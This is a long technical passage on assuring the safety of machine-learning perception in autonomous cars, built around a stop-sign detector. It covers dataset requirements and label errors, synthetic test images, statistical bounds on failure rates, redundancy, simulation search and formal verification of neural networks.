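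Other measures weight whole objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe distance, and estimates the effect of a possible collision. *EPSM* (2025) combines the severity of a collision with how urgently the car needs to perceive the object, using measures such as time to collision. Pedestrians are difficult for such methods because a person standing at the kerb may step into the road at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this uncertainty.

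All these weights would be misleading for a stop sign. The car is unlikely to hit the sign itself, so a measure based on that collision would give a missed sign almost no weight, even though missing it could send the car into crossing traffic. Measures based on the planner handle this better. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* describes one by Philion and colleagues that scores how far perception errors make the car's planned paths diverge. The score should reflect a missed sign that changes the plan from stopping to driving on.

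But a large change of plan, such as moving to an empty lane, can be harmless, while a small one can bring the car dangerously close to a cyclist. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) instead uses a rule to separate safe errors from unsafe ones. For objects that matter for planning, it counts a detection as unsafe if it places the object's nearest surface farther away than it really is by more than a set margin. The right margin depends on how much space the planner leaves around objects, so a developer who changes the planner has to recheck the requirement on the detector, even if the network is the same.

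## Training and test data as part of the safety argument

MLR1 sets a minimum score for the network, but the network learns what a stop sign looks like only from labelled images. A gap in those images therefore has the same effect as a gap in a written specification. For this reason, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats data as an encoding of the requirements. A reviewer may notice that a ten-page specification never mentions rain at night, but probably won't notice that none of 52,000 images shows it. Because gaps in data are hard to see, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of the data, and developers must be able to trace data requirements to the AI system's safety requirements.

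### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work on data into phases. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker Qualcomm, describes these phases in more detail. The stop-sign examples below are invented.

| Phase | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Find weaknesses in the data that could violate a safety requirement | Images of signs behind branches may be missing |
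| Requirements | State what the data must contain | Include signs that are up to 50% hidden |
| Design | Choose sources and the information to store with each image | Film tree-lined roads in summer and note how much of each sign is hidden |
| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the images | Draw a box around each whole sign |
| Verification | Check the data against the written requirements | Count the partly hidden signs |
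| Validation | Check that the data suit their intended use | Train a network on them and try it on British roads |
| Maintenance | Update the data while the cars are in use | Add new sign designs |

Safety analysis continues through the requirements, design and implementation phases. Analysts can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For stop signs, they might consider the effect of no images of signs lit only by headlights, fewer images in heavy rain than planned, or bounding boxes in the wrong place. Abbaspour and colleagues note that HAZOP is laborious and relies on expert judgement.

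Data can pass verification by meeting the stated requirements but fail validation because they are unsuitable for their intended use. For example, images that all show signs used in Britain meet a requirement to include only British signs, but they may be unsuitable if they all come from roads where traffic keeps right.

### Five requirements on the stop-sign data

Hawkins sets data requirements under four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance is how well the data represent the roads and the vehicle. Accuracy concerns the boxes and labels, and balance concerns the number of samples in each class. Completeness is how fully the data include the conditions in MLR2. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images, which cover 43 classes of sign, come from Germany.

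| Requirement | Criterion | Why Hawkins considers it met |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: the images represent those from the car's camera | Relevance | The recording camera was a different one, but with comparable characteristics and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | The team removed images of other signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Accuracy | The labellers had training, and the team checked random samples |
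| DR4: every sign in the British regulations has the same number of samples | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit images |
| DR5: the data represent each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Completeness | The team added synthetic images because heavy rain was scarce |

Hawkins presents these data requirements as examples, and a full set would need more. None of them covers images without road signs, although Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as objects the detector could mistake for a stop sign. The safety requirement on false detections therefore has no matching data requirement.

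### German images for a British car

Equal resolution is weak evidence for DR1. Two cameras with the same number of pixels can differ in lens, exposure, colour processing and mounting position. Hawkins also gives no measurements to support the word "comparable".

A developer could measure the difference by driving both cameras along the same roads and training a classifier to tell their images apart. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, used this kind of test on two public datasets of motorway traffic. The classifier identified which dataset a recording came from with more than 90% accuracy, but did no better than guessing when both sets of recordings came from the same dataset. The shift between the datasets reduced the accuracy of networks that predict lane changes by up to 70%. These networks used vehicle movements rather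 than images, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about road signs, but the test would work for cameras too. Because a classifier may also detect harmless differences, such as a slight colour tint, the developer should also compare how often the detector misses the same signs through each camera.

The change of country is a bigger problem for DR2. Removing German signs that aren't used in Britain still leaves the British ones missing. For example, the British give-way sign has the words "GIVE WAY" on it, and the German one is blank. A speed-limit sign with the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 mph, or about 80 km/h, in Britain. If the label includes the German unit, the car will set the wrong speed even when the detector reads the number correctly.

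Stop signs are less affected because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But British traffic keeps left, so signs beside the car's lane usually appear on the left of the image instead of on the right, as in the German images. A network could have learned to rely on signs being on the right, much as planners trained in Boston may learn to keep right. Testing on images from British roads would show whether it had.

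The team's evidence for DR4 doesn't match the requirement. The British regulations define far more than 43 signs, so a dataset with 43 classes cannot contain an equal number of samples of each sign. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes more equal in size but adds no images of the rare designs. Suppose the merged class has 1,150 images of deer signs and 50 of toad signs, and the detector misses 2% of the deer signs and 60% of the toad signs. It misses 53 of 1,200 overall, or 4.4%, so its failure on toad signs is not visible in the average. Merging is reasonable if the car should react to all these signs in the same way, but the developer still has to test each design separately.

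### Too many combinations for the images

If the 52,000 images were evenly distributed over the 1,728 combinations of conditions in MLR2, each combination would have about 30. But completeness applies to every class of sign, and with 43 classes there are 74,304 combinations, which average 0.7 images each. Even if half of these combinations were impossible, the average would rise only to 1.4. Real recordings are also much less evenly distributed, because most driving takes place in ordinary weather.

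Hawkins judges DR5 by the distribution of each condition separately. This is not enough, because a dataset might include plenty of heavy rain by day and plenty of dry nights but no heavy rain at night.

The images may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but it is probably the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 51,840 images in 43 classes. According to the download page, *GTSRB dataset*, each physical sign appears in 30 images. That would make 1,728 physical signs, which happens to equal the number of combinations in MLR2, so each combination would have, on average, one sign photographed 30 times. The images are also close crops around a single sign, which suit a network that classifies signs but not one that must find them in a full camera frame.

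### Covering pairs of conditions

Software testers often handle such numbers with pairwise coverage, in which every pair of levels from two different factors occurs in at least one test. Three of the six factors in MLR2 have four levels and the other three have three, which gives 183 such pairs, including heavy rain with darkness and thick fog with severe damage. Each image covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors, so about 20 well-chosen images could cover them all.

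Developers can easily claim pairwise coverage without achieving it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, reduces 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios and reports that they cover all pairs. However, its six pedestrian appearances and five crossing angles form 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them, so at least five are missing.

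Full pairwise coverage can still miss failures that depend on three or more factors. If a detector misses severely damaged signs only in heavy rain and darkness, that combination makes up 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36 of all possibilities, and a set of 20 images would include it only about 40% of the time. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives a real example. A network detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours changed to white, it missed the car. When the type of car also changed, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

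*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. That figure may not apply to neural networks. Failures in ordinary software often depend on a few conditions that select a faulty branch of the code, but a network's output depends on the whole image, including things that nobody listed as factors to test. According to the paper, testers typically add random tests to these combinations.

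### Coverage and the mix of conditions on the road

A dataset that covers every pair of conditions gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so its mix of conditions differs from the road's. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), sets that covered combinations of two, three and four factors failed to reproduce the developer's quality figures for an object detector. Such sets can help find failures, but their average results don't estimate the failure rate on the road.

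*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, recommends checking that the mix of conditions in the data is representative before checking that the combinations of conditions are complete, arguing that adding data to correct the mix would invalidate an earlier check of completeness. But if completeness only means that every combination is present, adding images cannot undo it. Adding images of rare combinations does change the mix, so the opposite order may be more sensible. Developers can also avoid the conflict by keeping two datasets or by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs.

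Coverage figures also depend on what the developer compares the data with. For example, a set of scenarios can cover everything in a week of summer recordings and still contain no snow. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) collected more than 200,000 scenarios from a motorway dataset and showed that 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions, but they left the completeness of the driving data itself to future research.

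### Missing and inaccurate labels

Like the containment criterion of Cheng and colleagues, DR3 needs a limit on the size of the box. Hawkins's random checks can find badly drawn boxes but may not reveal signs that nobody labelled. Hawkins does not say how many boxes were checked or what share had errors. Even if a team checks 300 random boxes and finds no errors, up to about 1% of all boxes could be wrong.

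Missing labels are common in public driving datasets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. The best automatic methods for detecting label errors missed up to 66% of them.

The study's labelling rules would exclude wheelchair users, as in the earlier pedestrian detector example. Annotators labelled an object as a pedestrian only if they judged it to be a real human who was standing, walking or running, and KITTI has a separate class for people who are sitting.

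In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI but by only 5.1% in Cityscapes, another driving dataset. The KITTI figure overstates the number of mistakes because KITTI's original labels include "don't care" regions, where objects were deliberately left unlabelled. When only objects at least 40 pixels high with a class probability of at least 80% are counted, missing objects amounted to 2.4% of the original labels and badly placed boxes to 5.5%.

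The new labels greatly changed some test results. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 on KITTI with those labels and 27.3 with the new ones. It had probably learned to ignore the kinds of objects that the original labels left out, which means that much of the drop reflects a change in what counts as an object. Grounding DINO, which can detect objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first place among six detectors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable across the datasets, but a developer choosing the detector with the highest KITTI score would have picked a different one under the new labels.

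Stop signs are easier to label than distant pedestrians, so these error rates may not apply to them. Even a few missing labels matter, though, because SR1 allows the detector to miss a sign in only 5% of frames, and a miss isn't counted if the sign has no label. To estimate how many labels are missing, a second team could label a random sample of whole images without seeing the first team's boxes.

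### Synthetic images as evidence

Hawkins's team used simple mathematical models to create images of fog, and generative AI for glare and rain. A common fog model changes each pixel as follows:

pixel in fog = e^(−βd) × clear pixel + (1 − e^(−βd)) × fog colour

Here *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a sign keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 metres but only 9% at 80 metres. If a developer instead adds the same haze to the whole image, signs at different distances lose the same amount of contrast, and distant ones may be unrealistically easy to detect. Even with the correct distances, the model does not include drops on the lens or the glow of headlights in fog.

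Generative AI can produce more varied effects, but it may also alter the sign so that its label is wrong. Hawkins relies on random checks to find such errors. A person can judge whether generated rain looks realistic, but not whether it affects the network as real rain does.

Results from 2026 suggest that generated images can help with training but only partly replace real ones. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, Singapore scenes restyled to look like Boston improved the detector slightly less than half as much as adding real Boston drives did, although the real drives also added more data.

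Synthetic images are riskier in tests than in training. If poor synthetic images spoil the training, a test on real images can reveal the problem, but a test on synthetic images may miss it. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues found a similar problem with artificial label errors. Methods that had been good at finding artificial errors struggled with real ones, and simply ranking a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence worked better. On Cityscapes, even that ranking found only 44% of the real errors, and 72% of its warnings were false.

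*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for measuring the coverage of generated driving simulations, records whether each result is valid as test evidence, as well as what happens in the scene. To check the validity of generated rain, for example, a developer could compare a detector's miss rates in real and generated light rain. Similar rates would support using the generator but would not prove that its heavy rain is equally realistic. A failure on a synthetic image is a useful warning that the developer can investigate with real images, but a pass is much weaker evidence.

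### Keeping test data independent

Hawkins uses three datasets. The development data train the network, the internal test data help the team choose among candidate networks, and the verification data test the chosen one. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but Hawkins doesn't explain how the team selects them. If the dataset is GTSRB and the selection is random, almost every sign in the internal test data also appears in the development data, because each sign has 30 images. The network could then do well by recognising individual signs. Keeping all images of a sign in the same dataset would prevent this. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that even separate recordings may not be independent if they come from the same streets in the same weather.

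Choosing among many candidate networks also makes internal test results too optimistic. Suppose 100 networks all have a true score of 0.89, just below the 0.90 in MLR1, and chance moves each test result up or down by about 0.01. The best result will probably be about 0.915, so the team would select a network that appears to meet the requirement but doesn't. Testing the chosen network on new images removes this bias, but if the team retrains the network until it passes on those images, they are no longer independent.

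For this reason, people outside the development team create the verification data. They also alter existing images to add conditions that are hard to photograph. If those images come from the development data, the network has already been trained on the same signs and backgrounds. Using the same image generator for training and verification would also link the two datasets, because the network could learn to cope with that generator's rain but not with real rain. The verification team should therefore alter only new images and use a different generator.

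### Why test data need a different mix

Balanced training data give a network enough examples of rare signs to learn from. Test data have other purposes, such as finding failures and estimating how often they will occur on the road. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and that they should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. For example, Hawkins's verification team adds partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

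An average over such data usually overstates the miss rate on the road because, as in the earlier low-sun example, the average depends on how often each condition occurs. To correct for this, the developer needs to record the conditions in each test image and know how common those conditions are on the road.

Giving up completeness is harder to justify. MLR2 applies to the whole range of listed conditions, so if the verification data contain no severely damaged signs in heavy rain, they provide no direct evidence that the detector meets the requirement in those conditions. The developer must add such images, justify relying on results from similar cases, or report the gap to the team responsible for the rest of the car.

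## What testing can show about the failure rate

Suppose the stop-sign detector finds every sign in its verification data. The value of this result depends on how many separate approaches to a sign the data contain and how closely those approaches resemble driving in Britain. A few hundred approaches can be enough to set an upper limit on the rate of missed signs. Setting a limit on the collision rate by the same method takes millions of kilometres of driving, and setting one on the death rate takes hundreds of millions.

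### The measured failure rate

Burton defines the measured failure rate of a machine-learning system as a fraction:

measured failure rate = (tested inputs that meet the assumptions but break the guarantees) / (tested inputs that meet the assumptions)

If the detector misses the sign on 3 of 1,000 approaches that meet the assumptions, its measured failure rate is 0.3%. This rate counts every tested input equally, but the acceptance formula in the safety contract weights each input by its probability on the road. Burton therefore wants the test inputs to follow the estimated mix of conditions in the ODD.

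A measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate above zero. If the detector misses a sign with probability *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent, it finds all the signs on *n* approaches with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer chooses a small number α, the tolerated chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes by luck, and sets *n* so that this probability is no higher than α:

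n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) derives the same bound for fatal accidents per kilometre. The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln(20), or about 3, so the required number of failure-free trials is about three divided by the permitted failure rate.

In the earlier example, the car was allowed to miss up to 0.5% of stop signs, so the test requires 598 approaches without a miss. Counting frames instead of approaches would not work, because 598 frames might all show the same sign.

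The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose failure rate is at or above the limit passes the test no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a passing detector is below the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 detectors, of which 10 never miss a sign and 990 have a failure rate exactly at the limit. All 10 perfect detectors pass, but so do about 50 of the others, so only about one in six of those that pass is below the limit.

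### How far a car must drive without a collision

For a whole car, engineers usually count events per kilometre. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of none over a distance *d* is e^(−rd). To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below *r*, a car must therefore drive ln(1/α)/r without a collision. ISO 21448 gives this formula in an annex, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental.

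To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one collision per 3.85 million km, the car would have to drive 3.85 million × 3.0, or about 11.5 million km, without a collision. The developer can also plan a longer test that allows one or two collisions. The table gives the distances in millions of kilometres.

| Collisions allowed in the test | 67% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
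|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 24.2 | 32.4 |

The table has a 67% column because ISO 21448 uses that confidence level in its example, though the standard sets no minimum. The Darmstadt review says that raising confidence from 67% to 99% multiplies the required distance by 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2. Either way, a developer can cut the test distance by about three-quarters by accepting 67% confidence instead of 99%, which the review says would need a good justification.

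The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the team plans for no collisions, has one, and then extends the drive to 18.3 million km in the hope of having no more. A car exactly at the limit can now pass in two ways, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team keeps to its original plan, it must start the test again after a collision, normally after changing the car.

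Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting rules in advance for when to stop. Their main benefit is that the team can keep driving after a collision without starting again. They rarely shorten a collision-free drive. The reviewers calculate that, at 99% confidence, a common sequential test could shorten one only if it wrongly rejected more than about 92% of cars at the better safety level it was designed to accept.

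To be reasonably sure of passing the simple test, the developer needs a car much safer than the limit. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of driving 11.5 million km without a collision, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Software updates make the required distance even harder to reach. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 500 km a day, takes about 230 days to cover 11.5 million km. If the developer retrains the network after 200 days, the 10 million km driven so far tested the old network, and strictly the count restarts at zero.

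Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so estimating their rate takes more miles of driving. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who have about one fatality per 100 million miles. At the time, the robotaxi company Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes one fatal accident per million hours of human driving and an average speed of 30 mph, and calculates a requirement of more than 30 million miles. For a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, the requirement rises to 30 billion miles.

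The 30 million miles is a minimum, because it is the average distance between fatal accidents. A car as dangerous as a human driver would cover it without a fatal accident 37% of the time. For 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver, it would have to drive three times as far without a fatal accident.

### When the assumptions are wrong

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, that the test has the same mix of conditions as later use, and that the car does not change. Each assumption can be false without any sign of it in the test results.

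If collisions come in clusters of ten, as in the earlier example of a new stop sign that every car with the same network may miss, an average of one collision per 3.85 million km means one cluster per 38.5 million km. A fleet exactly at the limit would then have a 74% chance of completing 11.5 million km without a collision, instead of 5%. The developer would need about 115 million collision-free km to restore 95% confidence.

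Testing on the wrong mix of roads can be just as misleading. Suppose a car has one collision per 20 million km on motorways and one per million km in cities. If 95% of the test driving is on motorways, the car averages one collision per 10.3 million km during the test and has about a one-in-three chance of passing. Customers who drive half their distance in cities would have one collision per 1.9 million km, twice the permitted rate. *On a Formal Model* similarly warns that a developer could easily accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads.

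The assumption that the car does not change is hard to relax for neural networks, because networks with equal test scores can have different weaknesses. The team can replay its recordings through the retrained network and compare the detections, which avoids much of the repeat driving. But the replay shows only what the new network detects. If the car would now brake earlier, the recorded traffic cannot react, so the replay doesn't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

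Rare events are a problem even if all three assumptions hold. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers a developer with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recordings and 10 billion miles of simulation based on those recordings. Many kinds of event that each happen once in 100 million miles will be missing from the recordings, and therefore probably from the simulations, even though such events can be frequent when taken together.

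For example, if 50 kinds of fatal event each occur once in 500 million miles, together they cause one death per 10 million miles. There is a 37% chance that none of them occurs in the road test. If one does occur and the engineers fix its cause completely, 49 kinds remain and the death rate falls by only 2%. Engineers can therefore fix every failure they find in testing and still barely reduce the death rate on the road.

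### Weighting by the operational profile

An operational profile lists the conditions a car will meet and how often it will meet each one. With a profile, the developer can test rare conditions heavily and correct the average afterwards. The following numbers are invented:

| Condition | Approaches tested | Signs missed | Miss rate | Share of approaches on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 70% |
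| Dry night | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Heavy rain at night | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% | 5% |

The detector misses 70 of 6,000 signs, or 1.2%, which is more than twice the 0.5% limit. Weighting each miss rate by its share on the road gives 0.07% + 0.10% + 0.15% = 0.32%. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence raises this to about 0.43%, which is still below the limit, so the detector passes.

But the result depends on the last column. If heavy rain at night makes up 15% of approaches and clear days 60%, the same detector misses 0.61% of signs and fails the requirement. More test images would not resolve this uncertainty, which is about the weather and when customers drive. A developer could set the requirement for the worst plausible profile, or require each condition to meet the limit separately, as Shahbeigi and colleagues do for their partial domains.

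Like Czarnecki and Kuwajima's groups of conditions, a profile also works only if somebody has thought to list the conditions that matter.

In principle, road tests could use the same correction. The team would include difficult routes more often than ordinary driving does, then give those results proportionally less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The Darmstadt reviewers found no published attempt to calculate how far difficult routes shorten a road test. They see the main obstacle as describing a route mathematically, since its shape, traffic, weather and light can all affect the car, separately and in combination.

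### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a car before the final test, and they can use Bayesian statistics to take that knowledge into account. They express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible collision rates, and update the prior with the test results.

Changing only the prior can greatly change the required test distance. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, gives the same 11.5 million km as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero, gives 7.4 million km. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a shorter test, and recommends the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

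Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. The analyst states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and then uses the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose the developer is 80% sure, before the test, that the collision rate is no more than a tenth of the limit *r*. The worst case puts that 80% at exactly a tenth of the limit and the other 20% just above the limit. After a distance *d* without a collision, the probability that the car is within the limit is:

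0.8 × e^(−0.1rd) / [0.8 × e^(−0.1rd) + 0.2 × e^(−rd)]

This reaches 95% after 6.7 million km. Other starting beliefs give very different distances:

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Collision-free distance for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0 million km |
| 50% | 12.6 million km |
| 80% | 6.7 million km |
| 90% | 3.2 million km |

The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the analyst leaves unstated, but it takes the stated belief as given. An assessor who gives the car a 10% chance of being that good would ask for nearly seven times as much driving as a developer who gives it a 90% chance. Both have done the maths correctly, so they have to argue about the evidence for their beliefs.

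For a neural network, the evidence behind the starting belief often comes from an earlier version. The Darmstadt reviewers warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour, so that this evidence no longer represents it. The starting belief must also not rely on results from the test itself. If the developer is 80% sure partly because the first 3 million km went well, those kilometres cannot also count towards the 6.7 million.

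### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more frequent than collisions, so a team can learn about them from a shorter test. Extreme value theory describes how quickly the largest measurements become rarer as they increase, which lets engineers estimate the frequency of events more extreme than any they have seen.

One useful measurement is the braking a car would need to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Suppose this exceeds 5 m/s² on 100 occasions in a million kilometres, and that a collision occurs if it exceeds 9 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. For high enough thresholds, theory suggests that the excess over the threshold roughly follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

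P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how quickly larger ones become less likely. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With σ = 0.67 m/s², the probability that a near miss exceeds the threshold by more than 4 m/s² is e^(−6), or 0.25%. At a hundred near misses per million km, that gives one collision per 4 million km, just within the limit of one per 3.85 million km. The test was less than a tenth as long as the standard one.

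The estimate is much less precise than it looks, because 100 near misses determine ξ only to within about 0.1 (one standard error). With σ adjusted to fit the same data, the car has a collision every 1.7 million km if ξ is 0.1 and every 27 million km if ξ is −0.1. A million kilometres of driving therefore narrows the collision rate only to a sixteen-fold range, and the true rate could easily lie outside it.

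The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. That is plausible if the car sometimes brakes late, but not if its network misses a pedestrian altogether. The car may brake perfectly whenever it detects someone and not at all when it doesn't, so its near misses wouldn't help predict the collision. If the team uses the car's own object list to find near misses, it will also overlook people the network missed. A separate reference sensor would solve that problem, but near misses caused by late braking still wouldn't show how often the car fails to brake at all.

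*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rates the method as good for calculating its savings and as poor to good for validity, depending on how engineers apply it.

### Dividing the claim into parts

A developer can also shorten the test by splitting the claim into parts. ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking, where an unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision. It takes the limit from traffic statistics by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. In a country with 770 billion km of driving and 200,000 such collisions a year, the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km.

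In a simple test, every unnecessary stop is counted as a collision. But suppose another vehicle follows closely in only 10% of cases, and its driver fails to react in half of those. One stop in 20 then causes a collision, so one unnecessary stop per 192,500 km is acceptable, and the required test distance falls from 11.5 million km to about 580,000 km. The shorter distance is enough if both percentages are right, but they may depend on the car, because one that brakes for shadows under bridges will do so most often on busy motorways.

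Redundancy may allow a larger reduction in validation data. Researchers at the University of York cite BMW's *Safety integrity framework* for the claim that two-out-of-three voting cuts the data needed by a factor of 100 or more. In such a design, three separate channels detect obstacles, and the car acts on the result that at least two of them give. BMW used the framework to develop and release its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The framework states that its examples, particularly their numbers, sacrifice some realism for clarity.

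A calculation shows where such a factor could come from. Suppose the car may miss one obstacle in a million. Showing this by testing the whole system takes about 3 million encounters without a miss. If the three channels fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3p². Each channel may then miss one obstacle in 1,700, which takes 5,200 encounters without a miss to show. The reduction in testing is smaller if some misses affect all three channels at once, for example in dense fog.

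| Share of a channel's misses that affect all three | Permitted miss rate per channel | Encounters needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,700 | 5,200 | 580-fold |
| 1% | 1 in 10,300 | 31,000 | 97-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10-fold |

A hundredfold reduction therefore requires that only about 1% of misses are shared. To show this by observation at 95% confidence, the team would have to examine about 300 misses by one channel and find that the others shared none of them. At one miss per 10,300 encounters, collecting 300 takes about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the whole system would take. The saving is real only if other evidence supports the channels' independence, such as different types of sensor or tests in conditions that make every channel fail often.

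*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a statistical model by Berk and colleagues that allows for dependent sensor errors. It also notes that a second, fully independent channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither economical nor desirable. Three cameras whose networks were trained on the same images would be a particularly weak basis for the calculation, because the networks could have the same gaps.

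### Searching for failures in simulation

Most random tests cover situations the car handles easily, whereas a search is designed to find difficult ones. The engineer builds a simulated scene with adjustable features, such as the position of a parked van, the speed of a pedestrian behind it and the height of the sun. After each run, a program measures how close the car came to the pedestrian and adjusts the features to reduce that distance in the next run. It repeats this until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.

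Such a search can find in an hour a failure that random driving would take years to find, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the 10% depends as much on which runs the search program selected as on the car. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because a better program might have found one.

Importance sampling can turn some searches for failures into estimates of the failure rate. Suppose the dangerous combination of van, pedestrian and sun occurs in one of every 100,000 such scenes on the road, and the program generates it in one run out of ten. Each collision then counts as 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, of a collision. A hundred collisions in 1,000 runs give an estimated rate of 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or one collision per 100,000 scenes. Random sampling would need about 10 million runs to produce as many collisions.

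For this calculation, the developer needs to know how often the dangerous combination occurs on the road and record how often the program tested it. The estimate can also miss a second danger. If the car also fails when the pedestrian carries a large umbrella, and the program almost never tests umbrellas, the estimate will look precise but be too low. As with synthetic test images, the result also depends on whether simulated images affect the network as real ones do.

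The Darmstadt review compares ten ways of shortening road tests, including virtual driving and tests of selected scenarios. It finds gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and concludes that none can fully replace driving on real roads. Yet it also says that the test distances derived in the usual way are not feasible for highly automated cars. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests that cars whose drivers may look away need about as much test driving as current cars whose drivers must watch the road. By the statistics above, that much driving cannot show a much lower failure rate without other evidence.

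### Robustness tests and formal verification

A robustness test changes an image slightly and checks whether the network still gives the right answer. For one image, testing can only give an upper limit on how large a change the network can tolerate. If a detector stops detecting a sign after a brightness change of 0.02, it tolerates less than that, but a search that finds no failure at 0.01 may have missed one.

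Formal verification works from the other side, by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the answer. A tiny network shows how this works. It has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- score = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, where a positive score means "stop sign"

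A fast method calculates the range of each unit separately. This puts both h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 0.2 and the score between −0.1 and 0.3, so the method cannot rule out a missed sign. An exact method considers each case. If x₁ is larger, h₂ is zero, and if x₂ is larger, h₁ is zero. The two units are therefore never both positive, so the score is always at least 0.1, which rules out a missed sign.

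The number of cases the exact method must check can double with every unit that might be either on or off. Twenty such units give up to about a million cases, and 100 give up to about 10³⁰. Verification programs therefore use fast bounds to show that as many units as possible can only be on or only be off, and consider separate cases only for the rest. Larger permitted changes leave more units undetermined, so the difficulty of verification depends on the size of the change as well as the size of the network.

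Verification is easier when a single quantity controls how the image changes. If every pixel can vary separately, a million-pixel image can change in a million directions. Adding uniform haze moves all the pixels together along a single line, which crosses far fewer of the boundaries at which the network's units switch on or off.

An object detector is also harder to verify than a network that classifies a cropped sign, because the proof has to cover the box's position as well as its label, and the later step that discards overlapping boxes. The property must also be worth proving. A network that always answers "no sign" is useless, even though its answer stays the same under every possible change to the image.

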